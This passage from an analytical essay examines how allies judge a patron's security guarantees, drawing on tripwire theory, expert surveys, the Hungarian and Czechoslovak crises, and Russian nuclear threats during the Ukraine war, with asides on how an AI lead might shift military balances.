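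The relative strength of the two fears varies by region. For *Fit for Purpose?*, Preble, Grieco and Ashford surveyed foreign-policy experts from 26 American allies and partners in April and July 2025. Colleagues recommended the participants, so the sample is not representative. Among European experts who saw Russia as a primary threat, almost 80 per cent thought an American base would make their country safer, and 10 per cent thought it would make it less safe. Opinion in Asia and the Pacific was more divided. Experts there who worried most about China's military thought, by almost two to one, that bases would make their countries safer, but two-thirds of those with other main worries thought bases would make them less safe.

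Because of these two fears, an ally may not want its patron to fight for everyone. In *What Allies Want*, Henry studies the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55, when Chinese forces shelled small islands near the mainland that the Nationalist government on Taiwan still held. Henry argues that allies wanted the United States to be reliable, meaning that it would neither desert them nor start a war they did not want. If they had simply wanted loyalty, they should have urged it to defend every island. Henry adds in *Reliability and Alliance Interdependence* (2022) that allies may even praise the United States for deserting someone else if they fear escalation more than desertion. In February 1955 the US Navy helped the Nationalists evacuate one group of islands, the Dachens, and America's other Asian alliances survived.

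On a larger scale, a patron with limited forces may similarly reassure some allies by neglecting others. HCSS's *Shields and Spears* (2026) argues that the 2025 US security strategy, which focuses on the Western Hemisphere and China, may reassure Japan and South Korea but "leaves Europe in the cold".

### Troops as tripwires

A tripwire is a force too small to affect a battle. Schelling asked what 7,000 American troops could do in West Berlin and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." Such a force is meant to make the patron join the war once some of its soldiers have died.

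Reiter and Poast (2021), in *The Truth About Tripwires*, give two reasons to doubt that tripwire forces deter attacks. First, a leader who wants to avoid a war can often do so even after losing troops. Attacks killed American peacekeepers in Beirut in 1983 and American soldiers in Mogadishu in 1993, and both times the United States eventually withdrew. In the autumn of 1941, German attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 Americans, yet President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation. Second, an attacker who expects the patron to want revenge may still attack, hoping to seize the territory and dig in before the patron can send an army.

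Reiter and Poast also reject Schelling's favourite example, the garrison in West Berlin. Soviet and East German records show that leaders discussed closing access to the city but not invading it, even as a contingency. Reiter and Poast conclude that the garrison deterred nothing because no attack was planned. This goes a little too far, because if the danger of fighting Americans was obvious, Soviet leaders might never have discussed an invasion, and the records would not show that deterrence had worked.

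Korea provides better evidence. In March 1949 the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim said there might be 20,000, compared with about 60,000 South Korean soldiers, and Stalin refused to approve the attack. By September, North Korea estimated that only 500 to 2,400 Americans remained. Stalin agreed to an invasion in April 1950, after Kim assured him that the war would be over in days and that the Americans would not have time to respond.

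The comparison is imperfect because the Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon and the communists won the Chinese civil war between the two decisions. Reiter and Poast do not claim that the American withdrawal was enough to cause the invasion. But Stalin's repeated insistence on speed suggests that he was not relying on the United States staying out. The United States did send an army, and the question for Stalin was whether it would arrive too late.

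Experiments can test another part of the theory, that attacks on troops create public pressure for war. Steven Ward and Paul Musgrave asked Americans whether they would support intervention in imaginary conflicts. According to an extract on Hot Air (2018), support was only about three percentage points higher when the victim hosted tens of thousands of American troops than when it hosted none. A few thousand troops had the same effect, and an alliance treaty added about five points. Ward and Musgrave write in *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea are a viable tripwire?* that expectations about the outcome and costs of the fighting mattered most.

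Musgrave and Ward used two kinds of survey experiment in *The tripwire effect* (2023), and Reiter and Poast describe the effects as small, limited to some situations or absent. This is bad news for a patron that lags in AI, because its public would have good reason to expect a costly defeat. But Musgrave and Ward accept that actual deaths might have a stronger effect than reading that troops are stationed somewhere. In an experiment by Michael Tomz, which Reiter and Poast cite, people disapproved more strongly of a president who backed down if they had read that 20 Americans had already died.

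Troops can still be useful. *Being There* (Gartzke and Kagotani 2017), a draft paper using data since the Second World War, finds that deterrence worked better for allies with a larger share of American military capabilities on their territory. Forces nearby but outside the ally's territory were associated with more deterrence failures. Gartzke and Kagotani interpret troops on the ally's soil as a sign of commitment, but such troops also help defend the ally. This result and the Korean case both suggest that a patron should station forces where they would fight, in numbers that could make a difference.

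NATO's presence in the Baltic states illustrates the risk of stationing too few troops. In a 2016 war game by RAND, an American research organisation, Russian forces reached the outskirts of Tallinn and Riga in about 60 hours. The deaths of NATO soldiers might have made the alliance want to fight, but it would have had to retake Estonia and Latvia.

### What allies find reassuring

Allies do not agree on whether troops reassure them. In "Trivial Tripwires?", Brian Blankenship and Erik Lin-Greenberg compared tripwires with fighting forces, temporary shows of force, and forces kept offshore. Their main finding, as Mastro summarises it in *Reassurance and Deterrence in Asia*, was that fighting forces, such as a permanent base or a large deployment, made countries feel safest. The finding is based largely on surveys of defence experts in the Baltics and Central Europe.

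Experts in the survey by Preble and colleagues had very different preferences.

| American measure | Share who said it would make their country "significantly more secure" |
|---|---|
| Joint exercises | 44% |
| Naval patrols | 31% |
| Regular bomber patrols | 28% |
| Stockpiles | 27% |
| Troops in the country | 13% |

Another 40 per cent thought troops would make their country somewhat safer. The two surveys probably disagree because they asked different people. Experts in Estonia worry about a Russian army across the border, while those in Thailand or Brazil may see an American garrison as a way to get pulled into someone else's war. An exercise ends after a few weeks and carries less of that risk. It also does less to stop an invasion that begins after the ships have gone home. **The measures that most please allies may therefore be poor at deterring an attack, and the forces that deter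 best can be unwelcome.**

Mastro argues that results from Europe may not apply to Asia, partly because a deployment's strength depends on the enemy's strength. This objection is especially important for a patron that has fallen behind. American troops in Japan are more than a tripwire against China's present forces, but they would be little more than one if Chinese drones could destroy most of their aircraft and ships in a day.

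Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg, in *Rethinking Reassurance*, proposed sending drones and ship-based air defences instead of more soldiers. They reasoned that a president would be less tempted to withdraw weapons that put few Americans in danger, and former Baltic officials told them that advanced weapons would be welcome. The proposal requires the patron to have better drones than the adversary, and it reverses Schelling's logic, in which danger to Americans makes a promise to defend an ally believable.

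### Nuclear weapons on allied soil

Hosting a patron's nuclear weapons seems to add little to deterrence, going by Fuhrmann and Sechser's results.

Hosting American nuclear weapons does not reassure most allies either. In the survey by Preble and colleagues, 88 per cent of the experts whose main worry was China wanted an American nuclear guarantee, but only 48 per cent of them thought that hosting the weapons would make their country safer. Among experts whose main worry was competition between the great powers, 26 per cent thought so. A host country gets a visible sign of commitment, but it also becomes a more important target. West Germans had the same argument over the Euromissiles.

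The exceptions include respondents from Poland, South Korea, Italy and Taiwan, who were the most favourable to hosting nuclear weapons, though there were few from each country. The United States removed its last nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991, so bringing some back might reassure South Koreans more than it frightened North Korea.

### Consultation

NATO's Nuclear Planning Group gives allies information and a chance to influence American nuclear plans, but no vote on whether to use the weapons. In April 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Yoon Suk Yeol set up a similar body for South Korea, the Nuclear Consultative Group, three months after Yoon said publicly that his country might build its own bomb if the North Korean threat grew. South Korea also reaffirmed its promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. An American submarine able to carry nuclear missiles visited Busan that July.

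Unlike bases and troops, consultation can ease both of an ally's fears at once. South Korean officials can see that the United States has made serious plans to defend them, and they can object to plans that might start a war they do not want. Consultation affects an adversary less directly. North Korea does not know what officials say in these meetings, but it may face allies who can act together more quickly as a result.

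The historical evidence that consultation reassures allies is encouraging but weak. The Nuclear Planning Group has lasted for almost 60 years, and West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, two years after the group first met, but it had several other reasons to sign. Consultation also cannot remove the doubt about whether the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend an ally, because an American president can listen to allies for years and still make that decision alone.

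### When the patron threatens its own ally

These measures are all designed for cases in which the patron and the enemy are different states. But the Trump administration demanded control of Greenland, a self-governing part of the Danish kingdom, which the United States is committed to defend. RUSI's *NATO 3.0* says the most damaging part of Washington's recent treatment of its allies was its refusal to rule out force over Greenland, along with its threats to absorb Canada.

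Neither an American nuclear guarantee nor American troops can protect Denmark against the United States. The United States already has a base at Pituffik in northern Greenland, and in a confrontation with Denmark its garrison would help it take the island rather than deter an attack. Latin American experts surveyed by Preble and colleagues were similarly suspicious of the United States, and rated every American measure except joint exercises as making their countries less secure.

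The quarrel might have done less to encourage Russia than to alarm Denmark. On 21 January 2026 John Healey, then British defence secretary, went to Copenhagen and urged the allies to remember that Russia was their main adversary, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *UK defence secretary* (2026). If the dispute cut American credibility from 95 to 60 per cent, it would alarm the Danes, but 60 per cent is still 12 times the 5 per cent that Denis Healey, an earlier defence secretary, thought necessary to deter the Russians. This is reassuring only if Russian leaders would also put American credibility at 60 per cent.

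Since then, American policy has separated nuclear protection from conventional protection. RUSI reports that American officials repeatedly tell Europeans that the nuclear guarantee has not changed, while expecting them to take on more of the conventional defence. The Centre for European Reform's *Developing a European way of war* lists cuts to the fighters, bombers, submarines and refuelling aircraft that the United States would provide to NATO in a crisis. The United States also cancelled plans to send a battalion with long-range weapons to Germany. At their 2026 summit, NATO's leaders reaffirmed an "ironclad commitment" to defend each other, but one witness told the UK Parliament this had to be read alongside American officials' statements about the new division of labour.

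Europe is therefore already seeing the kind of guarantee that a patron behind in AI could offer, with the same nuclear weapons but less help in winning a conventional war. The United States is choosing to withdraw that help, whereas a patron that lagged in AI might have no choice. If Huth and Russett are right that the local military balance matters, the United States is keeping the nuclear part of the guarantee, which has the weaker record in crises.

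### Europe's search for another guarantee

Europeans began looking for alternatives to American nuclear protection even though, as Chevreuil (2025) observed, no one in authority in Washington had explicitly threatened to end it. Healey would have expected this, since a loss of confidence far too small to tempt Russia could still frighten Poland.

In July 2025 Britain and France signed the Northwood Declaration. They agreed that their nuclear forces would stay independent but could be coordinated, and created a joint group to oversee the coordination. They also said that any extreme threat to Europe would prompt a response from both of them, but did not define an extreme threat or say what the response would be.

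France has gone further with a policy called "forward deterrence", but it will not let allies share control, and the French president alone will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. *Les Défis de la Dimension Européenne*, an essay on the policy, quotes a French statement that there will be "no sharing of the ultimate decision", nor of its planning or implementation. Even with the new policy, France still has no good answer to Kennedy's question to de Gaulle about how it would convince the Germans.

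A Franco-British guarantee could deter Russia without reassuring Poland. The British and French arsenals threaten less damage than the American one, so they would deter Russia only if it saw a higher chance of retaliation. If Britain and France could inflict losses nine times as large as what Russia hoped to gain, that chance would have to exceed ten per cent. Poland would probably want a far higher chance before giving up American protection. Extra French warheads would increase the threatened damage, but Poland still would not know whether a French president would use them.

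Most European governments would rather keep their current relationship with the United States. CSIS's *What Allies Want* finds that even leaders who are publicly preparing for a different one usually add that the current one would be better.

### How much distrust there is

An ally's interest in building its own nuclear weapons is one sign of how much it distrusts its patron. West Germany, Italy, Norway, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all considered or started nuclear weapons programmes between the 1950s and the 1970s, according to *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). None of them has its own nuclear weapons today, so such interest can fade or give way to pressure.

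By this measure, distrust in 2025 was greater in Europe than in Asia. Preble and colleagues found that 36 per cent of experts from European countries without their own nuclear weapons wanted their country to acquire them. In Asia and the Pacific the figure was 17 per cent. Those who wanted the weapons were a minority even among respondents from Japan, South Korea and Poland. The interviews fit this pattern, since European experts were preoccupied with abandonment, while Asian experts also worried about entrapment.

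Ordinary South Koreans are much keener, and polls regularly find that most of them want their country to have its own nuclear weapons. A South Korean expert warned Preble and colleagues not to read too much into this, because the pollsters do not ask whether people would accept the costs. Doubts about the United States are real, however. The Center for Global Security Research's *Toward a New Strategic Approach to U.S. Extended Nuclear Deterrence* (2025) traces fears of decoupling in Northeast Asia to the early 2000s, when North Korea began to develop the means to threaten American territory.

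In Japan, people can seriously doubt the American guarantee without wanting nuclear weapons of their own. A senior defence official stressed the need for more consultation with the United States on nuclear weapons but gave no sign of wanting Japan to build them. Another Japanese respondent feared that the United States would make a "unilateral deal with China", which Japan might learn about only afterwards.

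## Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968

Nuclear powers can settle who controls a smaller country without making a deal, if one invades and the other stays out. The United States stayed out when the Soviet Union crushed an uprising in Hungary in November 1956 and when it invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968. Both countries belonged to the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, and neither had an American guarantee.

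Hungary is a better test than Czechoslovakia of whether nuclear superiority protects other countries. In 1956 the United States had more than 3,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had a few hundred. That October, American intelligence judged that Soviet leaders expected unacceptable damage from a nuclear war even if they struck first.

### Liberation and an assurance

Dwight Eisenhower's 1952 election campaign promised to liberate Eastern Europe, and Hungarian Review's *Liberation Cancelled!* describes the hopes this raised there. By July 1956 his administration had a more modest hope, that communist governments would gradually become more independent of Moscow, as Yugoslavia's had, according to *The 1956 Hungarian Revolution*, a draft Office of the Secretary of Defense history by Ronald Landa. The National Security Archive (2017), which published the study, summarises the policy as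 "keeping the pot boiling" without letting it boil over into a nuclear conflict.

On 21 October, two days after Poland's new leader had defied Khrushchev, a television interviewer asked Secretary of State John Foster Dulles whether the United States would do nothing if Soviet troops crushed the Poles. Dulles doubted that the United States would send troops, because that would "precipitate a full scale world war". On 23 October students in Budapest marched in sympathy with Poland. The march became an uprising, Soviet tanks moved in, and the reformer Imre Nagy returned as prime minister.

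Eisenhower told the National Security Council (NSC) on 26 October that Soviet leaders might start a global war if they thought they were losing Eastern Europe. His disarmament adviser, Harold Stassen, suggested reassuring them. Dulles then added a passage to the speech he gave in Dallas the next day, saying "We do not look upon these nations as potential military allies" (U.S. Department of State, *Address by the Secretary of State Before the Dallas Council*, 1956). Charles Bohlen, the ambassador in Moscow, repeated this to two Soviet ministers at a reception on 30 October, and Eisenhower told the American public much the same the following evening.

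The American Joint Chiefs of Staff disliked the assurance, which they thought would weaken American influence over any new Hungarian government. Alberico Casardi, a senior NATO official, was willing to promise that NATO would not recruit Hungary, but he wanted to keep Soviet leaders guessing about whether it would intervene. He warned that if NATO ruled out intervention, hardliners could claim "carte blanche" for repression, but Dulles had already more or less ruled it out on television.

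### Options the administration turned down

Landa found that officials discussed several stronger measures, none of which Eisenhower adopted:

- NSC staff considered secretly arming the rebels, and moving American forces as a warning.
- Stassen wanted to offer to withdraw some American troops from Western Europe if Soviet troops left Hungary. The Joint Chiefs feared this would lead to demands for a complete American withdrawal.
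- Robert Amory of the CIA proposed an ultimatum, backed by nuclear strikes on the city of Lvov and on mountain passes that Soviet reinforcements would use.

Amory admitted 30 years later that his plan must look like lunacy. But he had believed that the United States would never again have such a large nuclear advantage, and he wanted to use it. His superiors do not seem to have seriously considered the plan.

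The Suez crisis then took up most of the administration's attention. Israel invaded Egypt on 29 October under a secret plan with Britain and France, which soon joined the attack. On 1 November the NSC was due to discuss a new policy on Hungary, but Dulles told Eisenhower that the situation there had largely taken care of itself, and the council spent the meeting on Egypt. Within hours they learned that Soviet troops were returning and that Nagy had left the Warsaw Pact and declared Hungary neutral.

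At the United Nations, American diplomats had led the effort to discuss Hungary, but they now slowed it down, partly to keep the General Assembly's attention on Egypt. On 3 November the American representative, Henry Cabot Lodge, cast the vote that stopped the Security Council from meeting on 4 November. The Soviet assault on Budapest began at about four that morning.

It was probably too late by then for American diplomacy to matter. Soviet leaders had decided on 30 October to withdraw their troops, but reversed the decision the next morning. According to fragmentary notes of that morning's meeting, Khrushchev argued that withdrawing would look weak and encourage the Western powers, who would take Hungary as well as Egypt. The attack on Egypt made that worry worse. Some scholars think he took Bohlen's message the evening before as permission to intervene. The timing fits, but the notes do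 not record anyone mentioning the message.

In an unconfirmed report on 3 November, a Hungarian source told American attachés that the Soviet Union had 10 to 12 divisions and nearly 5,000 tanks in the country. By one count, 2,000 Hungarians were killed and 17,000 wounded. Nearly 200,000 people fled. More than 700 Soviet soldiers died. The new government executed Nagy and at least 200 others.

When an American firm interviewed 1,007 Hungarian refugees in Austria, 965 said that Hungarians had counted on Western help. Only 7 per cent of those 965 gave broadcasts by Radio Free Europe, an American-backed station, as the reason, while 21 per cent said that the West was the only possible source of help. People without a guarantee may therefore believe they have one simply because they need it.

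### Czechoslovakia and the cancelled summit

Alexander Dubček became leader of Czechoslovakia's Communist Party in January 1968 and soon lifted press censorship. As Soviet pressure on him grew, the Johnson administration said little, a caution that the Foreign Service Journal (2008) calls "exaggerated restraint". Secretary of State Dean Rusk summoned the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, only once before the invasion, to say that American public opinion was "beginning" to view the situation with alarm. The administration knew it could not use force, did not want Moscow to accuse it of meddling, and hoped for an agreement with the Soviet Union.

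That hope was nearly realised. President Johnson planned to announce on 21 August that he would visit the Soviet Union, and talks on limiting strategic missiles were also in prospect. On the evening of 20 August Dobrynin came to the White House and read out a message, which the U.S. Department of State's *Summary of Meeting* (1968) records in full. It said that Soviet troops were entering Czechoslovakia at its government's request, that this affected American state interests "in no degree", and that it should not harm relations between the two countries.

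Johnson, who missed a word or two, thanked him, promised to study the message with Rusk, and went back to discussing the announcement of his visit.

The mood had changed when the NSC met later that evening. The U.S. Department of State's *Notes of Emergency Meeting of the National Security Council* show Rusk saying that the timing proved the Soviet Union held the United States in contempt. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said, "There is no military action we can take." Vice President Hubert Humphrey thought that all they could do was "snort and talk." They dropped the summit announcement and took the matter to the United Nations.

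About 250,000 soldiers from the Soviet Union, Poland, Hungary and Bulgaria took part in the initial invasion of Czechoslovakia. The Czechoslovak army did not resist, and historians have counted about 137 Czechoslovak deaths by the end of 1968.

Soviet leaders seem to have expected the Americans to protest and then carry on as before, but they were not certain. Johnson told the NSC in early September that the Soviets had taken measures to make sure nobody blocked them, apparently referring to a missile alert on the day of the invasion. There is little sign that American restraint caused the invasion. Llewellyn Thompson, the ambassador in Moscow, attributed the invasion to Soviet fears that Dubček's reforms would spread and threaten the leaders' own power.

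The administration was bolder about Romania, another Warsaw Pact member without an American guarantee. After reports that Soviet troops might invade it too, Johnson gave a public warning on 30 August, and American officials told Dobrynin that an invasion would have "incalculable consequences". Dobrynin returned the next day to say that the reports were unfounded. The warnings may have helped prevent an invasion, but Thompson thought one unlikely anyway, because communist rule in Romania was secure.

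### Inability or concession

The simplest explanation for American inaction is that the Soviet Union was too strong locally. Hungary's neighbours were communist states and neutral Austria, so an American army had no easy way in. In 1968 the United States also had more than half a million troops in Vietnam.

Fear of nuclear war also mattered. Donald Quarles, the secretary of the Air Force, said the day after the assault on Budapest that the United States could not help "unless we are willing to risk a full scale atomic war". According to the intelligence estimate of 30 October, measures short of military intervention were unlikely to make Soviet leaders deliberately risk a general war, but a series of moves and countermoves might start one by accident. Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" worked here against the United States, which would have had to make the next move because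 Soviet troops were already in Hungary.

The risk the Americans would accept depended on how much they valued Hungary, and nuclear superiority does little for a country that its possible rescuer does not value highly. Suppose the United States would lose 99 units of value in a nuclear war and gain 0.1 from a free Hungary. By the earlier formula, V/(V + L), it would accept a risk of only about 0.1 per cent. If nuclear superiority halved its losses, that would rise to only 0.2 per cent.

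Békés (2003), in *The 1956 Hungarian Revolution and the Superpowers*, offers a more political explanation, arguing that both superpowers treated the 1945 division of Europe as a tacit agreement, although no official document recorded it. De Gaulle made a similar charge in 1968. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Summary Notes of the 590th Meeting of the National Security Council*, Rusk rejected it at the September meeting and insisted that the United States had never had any understanding with the Soviet Union about spheres of influence.

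Békés may be mistaking the United States' inability to save Hungary for a policy of giving it up. The Wilson Center's *Looking Back at the Cold War* describes American policy as "lacking power to promote liberation". Dulles also meant his assurance to make it easier for Soviet troops to leave Hungary, not to invite them to stay.

But inability to intervene does not explain everything the Americans did. They could have sent the rebels anti-tank weapons, as they later did for Ukraine, or followed Casardi's advice and kept quiet about intervention. When the military attaché in Budapest asked how to answer any request for arms, officials did not reply because they feared a reply could be misinterpreted. Sending weapons might only have prolonged a hopeless fight, so refusing them does not prove that a tacit agreement existed. Nyyssönen (2016) suggests a way to reconcile the two views, describing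 spheres of influence as "obscure and contested political constructions" that can still affect how governments behave. The Americans could plan around Soviet control without accepting it as legitimate.

### Why West Berlin was different

West Berlin is the strongest evidence that local military weakness alone does not make a nuclear power give up a place. Its garrison could not have held the city, but the United States stayed through the blockade of 1948–49 and Khrushchev's later threats. In August 1968, when Dobrynin said that the invasion of Czechoslovakia did not affect American interests, American officials replied that the United States had interests in Berlin and was committed to stopping the Soviet Union from overrunning it.

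| Place | Local balance | American commitment | American response |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Berlin, 1953 | Strongly favoured the Soviet Union | None to the protesters | Stayed out |
| Hungary, 1956 | Strongly favoured the Soviet Union | None | Protested at the United Nations |
| West Berlin, 1958–62 | Strongly favoured the Soviet Union | Public promise and a garrison | Refused to leave |
| Czechoslovakia, 1968 | Strongly favoured the Soviet Union | None | Protested and dropped the summit |

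Berlin offers an especially useful comparison because geography and the balance of forces were much the same in both halves of the city. In June 1953 Soviet tanks crushed an uprising in the eastern half, and American troops a few kilometres away did nothing to stop them. Eight years later the United States let East Germany build the Wall but kept its troops in the western half.

West Berlin differed from Hungary and Czechoslovakia in more than the American commitment. The Americans were defending something they already held in West Berlin, so the Soviet Union would have had to attack first, whereas the United States would have had to start the fighting in Hungary and Czechoslovakia. The United States had also made its promise to West Berlin because it cared about the city, so its resolve may have come partly from that interest rather than from the promise.

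### What an AI leader could expect

These invasions suggest that an AI leader could often dominate a nearby country that no rival had committed to defend. Rivals might condemn the leader, cancel meetings and accept refugees, but they would probably not risk a nuclear war. The Soviet Union did this while behind in nuclear weapons and most military technology, so a state with a large enough local military advantage does not need an AI lead.

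An AI lead could make the military balance lopsided in more places. China might struggle today to seize and hold a base on Indonesia's side of the Strait of Malacca, more than 2,000 kilometres from China's coast. If AI-controlled drones and ships let China dominate those waters, Indonesia's position would be more like Hungary's in 1956. Even then, the United States could send weapons to Indonesia far more easily than it could have sent them to Hungary, because Indonesia is surrounded by open sea.

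The same evidence is discouraging for any weak state that hopes a friendly country leading in AI will protect it without having promised to. American nuclear superiority did not help Hungary in 1956, and an American lead in AI might not help a country on Russia's border if Americans thought protecting it was worth very little risk.

The United States had given neither Hungary nor Czechoslovakia a formal guarantee, so its inaction cannot show whether it would have abandoned West Germany then or would abandon Japan now. According to current-calculus theory, that inaction should not have changed how much anyone trusted American promises to other countries. Rusk nevertheless told the NSC in September 1968 that there was "a real need to reassure the Alliance". Soviet troops had moved closer to West Germany, which gave its government reason to worry even if it trusted the United States as much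 as before.

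## Russia's war on Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States sent weapons but no soldiers. It had sent neither when Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956. Nearly five years after the 2022 invasion, Ukraine still holds about four-fifths of its territory. We can learn more from this war than from any other recent one about what a nuclear-armed state can do to a state without nuclear weapons, and what outsiders will risk to stop it.

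### The Budapest Memorandum

The collapse of the Soviet Union left Ukraine with the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal, according to Belenkina and Zsámboki's *Nuclear Disarmament and the Budapest Memorandum*. Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range warheads on its soil, but Moscow held the launch codes. The country agreed to send the weapons to Russia and join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In return, Russia, the United States and Britain signed the *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine’s accession to the Treaty* (1994), usually called the Budapest Memorandum.

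The three powers promised to respect Ukraine's borders, not to attack it and not to use economic pressure to control it. They also repeated an earlier promise not to use nuclear weapons against states that had none, unless such a state attacked them alongside a nuclear power. If anyone questioned whether a signatory was keeping its promises, all four would consult.

The Budapest Memorandum does not oblige anyone to defend Ukraine. The United States and Britain mostly promised not to harm it, so they did not break their word by staying out of the war. They also promised to seek help from the UN Security Council, but only if Ukraine faced aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used". Russia invaded with conventional weapons, so that promise did not apply. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review* adds that Russia could have vetoed any Council action anyway.

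The English title of the Budapest Memorandum uses the word "assurances", while the Russian and Ukrainian titles use words that mean "guarantees". All three versions are equally valid and contain the same promises, and none requires the signatories to fight.

In 2019, when Harvard's Belfer Center marked the 25th anniversary of the Budapest Memorandum, former American defense secretary Ash Carter still thought Ukraine had been right to give up its nuclear weapons, even though Russia had seized Crimea five years earlier. In 1994 Ukraine could not have launched the weapons without first taking control of them from Moscow. Keeping them would also have meant defying Russia and the United States while its economy was collapsing. But a working Ukrainian arsenal might have deterred the invasion of 2022, and other governments can see that Russia invaded a country that had given up its weapons in return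 for promises.

### Keeping NATO forces out

*Moscow Does Not Believe in Tears* (2024), a study by the American research organisation CNA, distinguishes two aims of Russia's nuclear threats: to deter NATO from joining the war and to compel it to stop arming Ukraine. Russia may also have hoped to frighten Ukraine into giving in. The threats may have achieved one of these aims and failed at another.

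As Russian troops crossed the border on 24 February 2022, President Vladimir Putin warned outsiders of consequences "such as you have never seen in your entire history". Three days later he ordered Russia's nuclear forces onto special alert. According to CSIS's *The Long Shadow*, a study of Russian nuclear signalling in the first 18 months of the war, the defence ministry added staff at command posts, but American officials saw no "muscle movements" by the forces themselves. The United States postponed and later cancelled a missile test to avoid any misunderstanding, while Russia carried out its own in April.

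NATO has not sent forces to fight in Ukraine, and President Biden refused to enforce a no-fly zone because American and Russian pilots might have shot at each other. On the face of it, Russia's threats deterred both steps.

But Biden had decided to avoid a war with Russia before Putin issued his threats. Stein (2023), in *Escalation Management in Ukraine*, reports that this was already one of Biden's priorities in October 2021. CSIS notes that NATO may never have intended to intervene, in which case there was no intervention for the threats to deter.

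Even if Putin's speeches did not make Biden cautious, Russia's nuclear weapons could still have done so. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said he thought about escalation every day because Russia had "the capability to destroy humanity". Bundy called this kind of caution existential deterrence.

It remains unclear whether NATO would have fought a Russia that had no nuclear weapons. NATO bombed Serbia in 1999 and Libya in 2011, although it had no duty to defend the people it was helping, but Russia would have been a much harder opponent. If there was a 20 per cent chance that NATO would have fought a non-nuclear Russia, there is at most a 20 per cent chance that Russia's nuclear weapons kept NATO out of the war. Records of White House meetings from late 2021 could narrow this estimate by showing whether advisers ruled out intervention mainly because they feared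 nuclear war or because Ukraine mattered too little to them.

Deterrence also protected NATO. Weapons for Ukraine passed through Poland and Romania, and Russia did not bomb the depots or convoys there, though it did carry out sabotage in NATO countries. Stein attributes this restraint to both the weakness of Russia's conventional forces and Biden's assurance that NATO would not fight unless Russia attacked it. CNA's *US NATO Russian Strategic Stability in Ukraine* (2023) suggests that it was easier to keep the war from spreading to new countries than to keep each side from gradually escalating inside Ukraine.

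Russia had a strong military reason to attack Poland and did not, which is encouraging for countries with a nuclear guarantee. But Poland's patron was also far stronger than Russia in conventional forces, and a patron that lagged in AI might not have that advantage.

### Slowing the supply of weapons

The United States and its allies began with portable missiles and gradually moved on to weapons they had at first refused to send.

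| Step | Months after the invasion |
|---|---|
| United States promises HIMARS rocket launchers | 3 |
| Britain, Germany and the United States promise tanks | 11 |
| Britain sends Storm Shadow missiles, which can reach Crimea | 15 |
| First F-16 fighters arrive | 29 |
| United States lets Ukraine fire ATACMS missiles deep into Russia | 33 |

Stein calls this approach "learning by doing". The United States would send a weapon, wait for Russia's reaction, and send something more powerful if nothing terrible happened. Russia said in September 2022 that supplying longer-range missiles would cross a red line, and it had threatened that an attack on Crimea would "ignite judgment day". When the weapons arrived, Russia did not attack the countries that had sent them.

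Russia's sharpest response came in November 2024. On the 19th, as Ukraine fired its first ATACMS missiles into Russia, Putin signed a new nuclear doctrine, which The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, says appeared to lower the threshold for nuclear use. The new doctrine allows a nuclear response to a conventional attack that critically threatens Russia's sovereignty or territory, whereas the previous one required a threat to the state's existence. It also treats an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack by both, which would cover Ukrainian attacks supported by the United States. Two days later, Russia fired an Oreshnik missile, apparently carrying dummy warheads, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Russia had warned the United States shortly before the launch, and Ukraine continued to fire ATACMS into Russia afterward.

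The threats therefore failed to stop the aid, but they probably slowed it. *Against Escalation Management*, an essay in The Liberal Patriot, criticizes the Biden administration for adjusting its aid to avoid provoking Russia. Aid was also delayed because factories could not keep up with demand and pilots needed months of training.

The best evidence that fear played a part is the delay in letting Ukraine fire ATACMS into Russia, because giving permission required no manufacturing and very little training. Ukraine had been using these missiles on its own territory since October 2023, but the United States did not let it fire them into Russia for another 13 months. American officials gave other reasons for the delay, such as that Russia had moved its aircraft out of range, but these do not explain why they eventually changed their minds.

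Comparing donors shows the limits of Russia's threats. Britain and France sent Ukraine long-range missiles in 2023, while Germany's chancellor, Olaf Scholz, refused to send the similar Taurus missile. All three countries faced much the same threats. Britain and France may have felt safer because they have their own nuclear weapons, but Poland has none and was among the boldest donors. Much of the difference must have come from domestic politics and the leaders themselves.

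Chatham House, a British think tank, said Russia's threats had been empty up to that point. The National Interest's *The Perils Of Escalation With Russia Are Still Very Real* argues, however, that safely crossing a red line does not prove the threat was a bluff, because pressure on Russian leaders to respond may build over time.

A string of safe steps is weak evidence that the next one is safe. If each of ten steps carried a 2 per cent chance of serious escalation, all ten would pass without it 82 per cent of the time. The policy would then probably look harmless in hindsight, even though it had carried an 18 per cent risk of serious escalation.

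### Making Ukraine yield

In September 2022 Ukraine routed Russian forces near Kharkiv. Putin said Russia would use all the means at its disposal to defend its territory and that this was "not a bluff". At the end of the month he annexed four Ukrainian regions, and his foreign minister said Russia's military doctrines applied to all Russian territory.

The scare peaked in October. American officials received intelligence that senior Russian commanders, apparently without Putin, had discussed when and how to use a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon. *Deter and Divide* (Williams, Hartigan and colleagues, 2023) records that Biden spoke of "the prospect of Armageddon". According to Bob Woodward's *War* (2024), American intelligence at one point put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 50 per cent. On 23 October Russia's defence minister began telling Western governments that Ukraine was preparing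 a dirty bomb, which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives. Those governments feared that the claim was a pretext.

The United States threatened "catastrophic consequences" if Russia used nuclear weapons, and signalled that it would respond with conventional weapons. Milley and his Russian counterpart discussed when Russian doctrine allowed nuclear use. International inspectors found no sign of a dirty bomb, and India's defence minister warned Russia against using nuclear weapons. On 27 October Putin said of a nuclear strike that there was "no point in that, neither political nor military".

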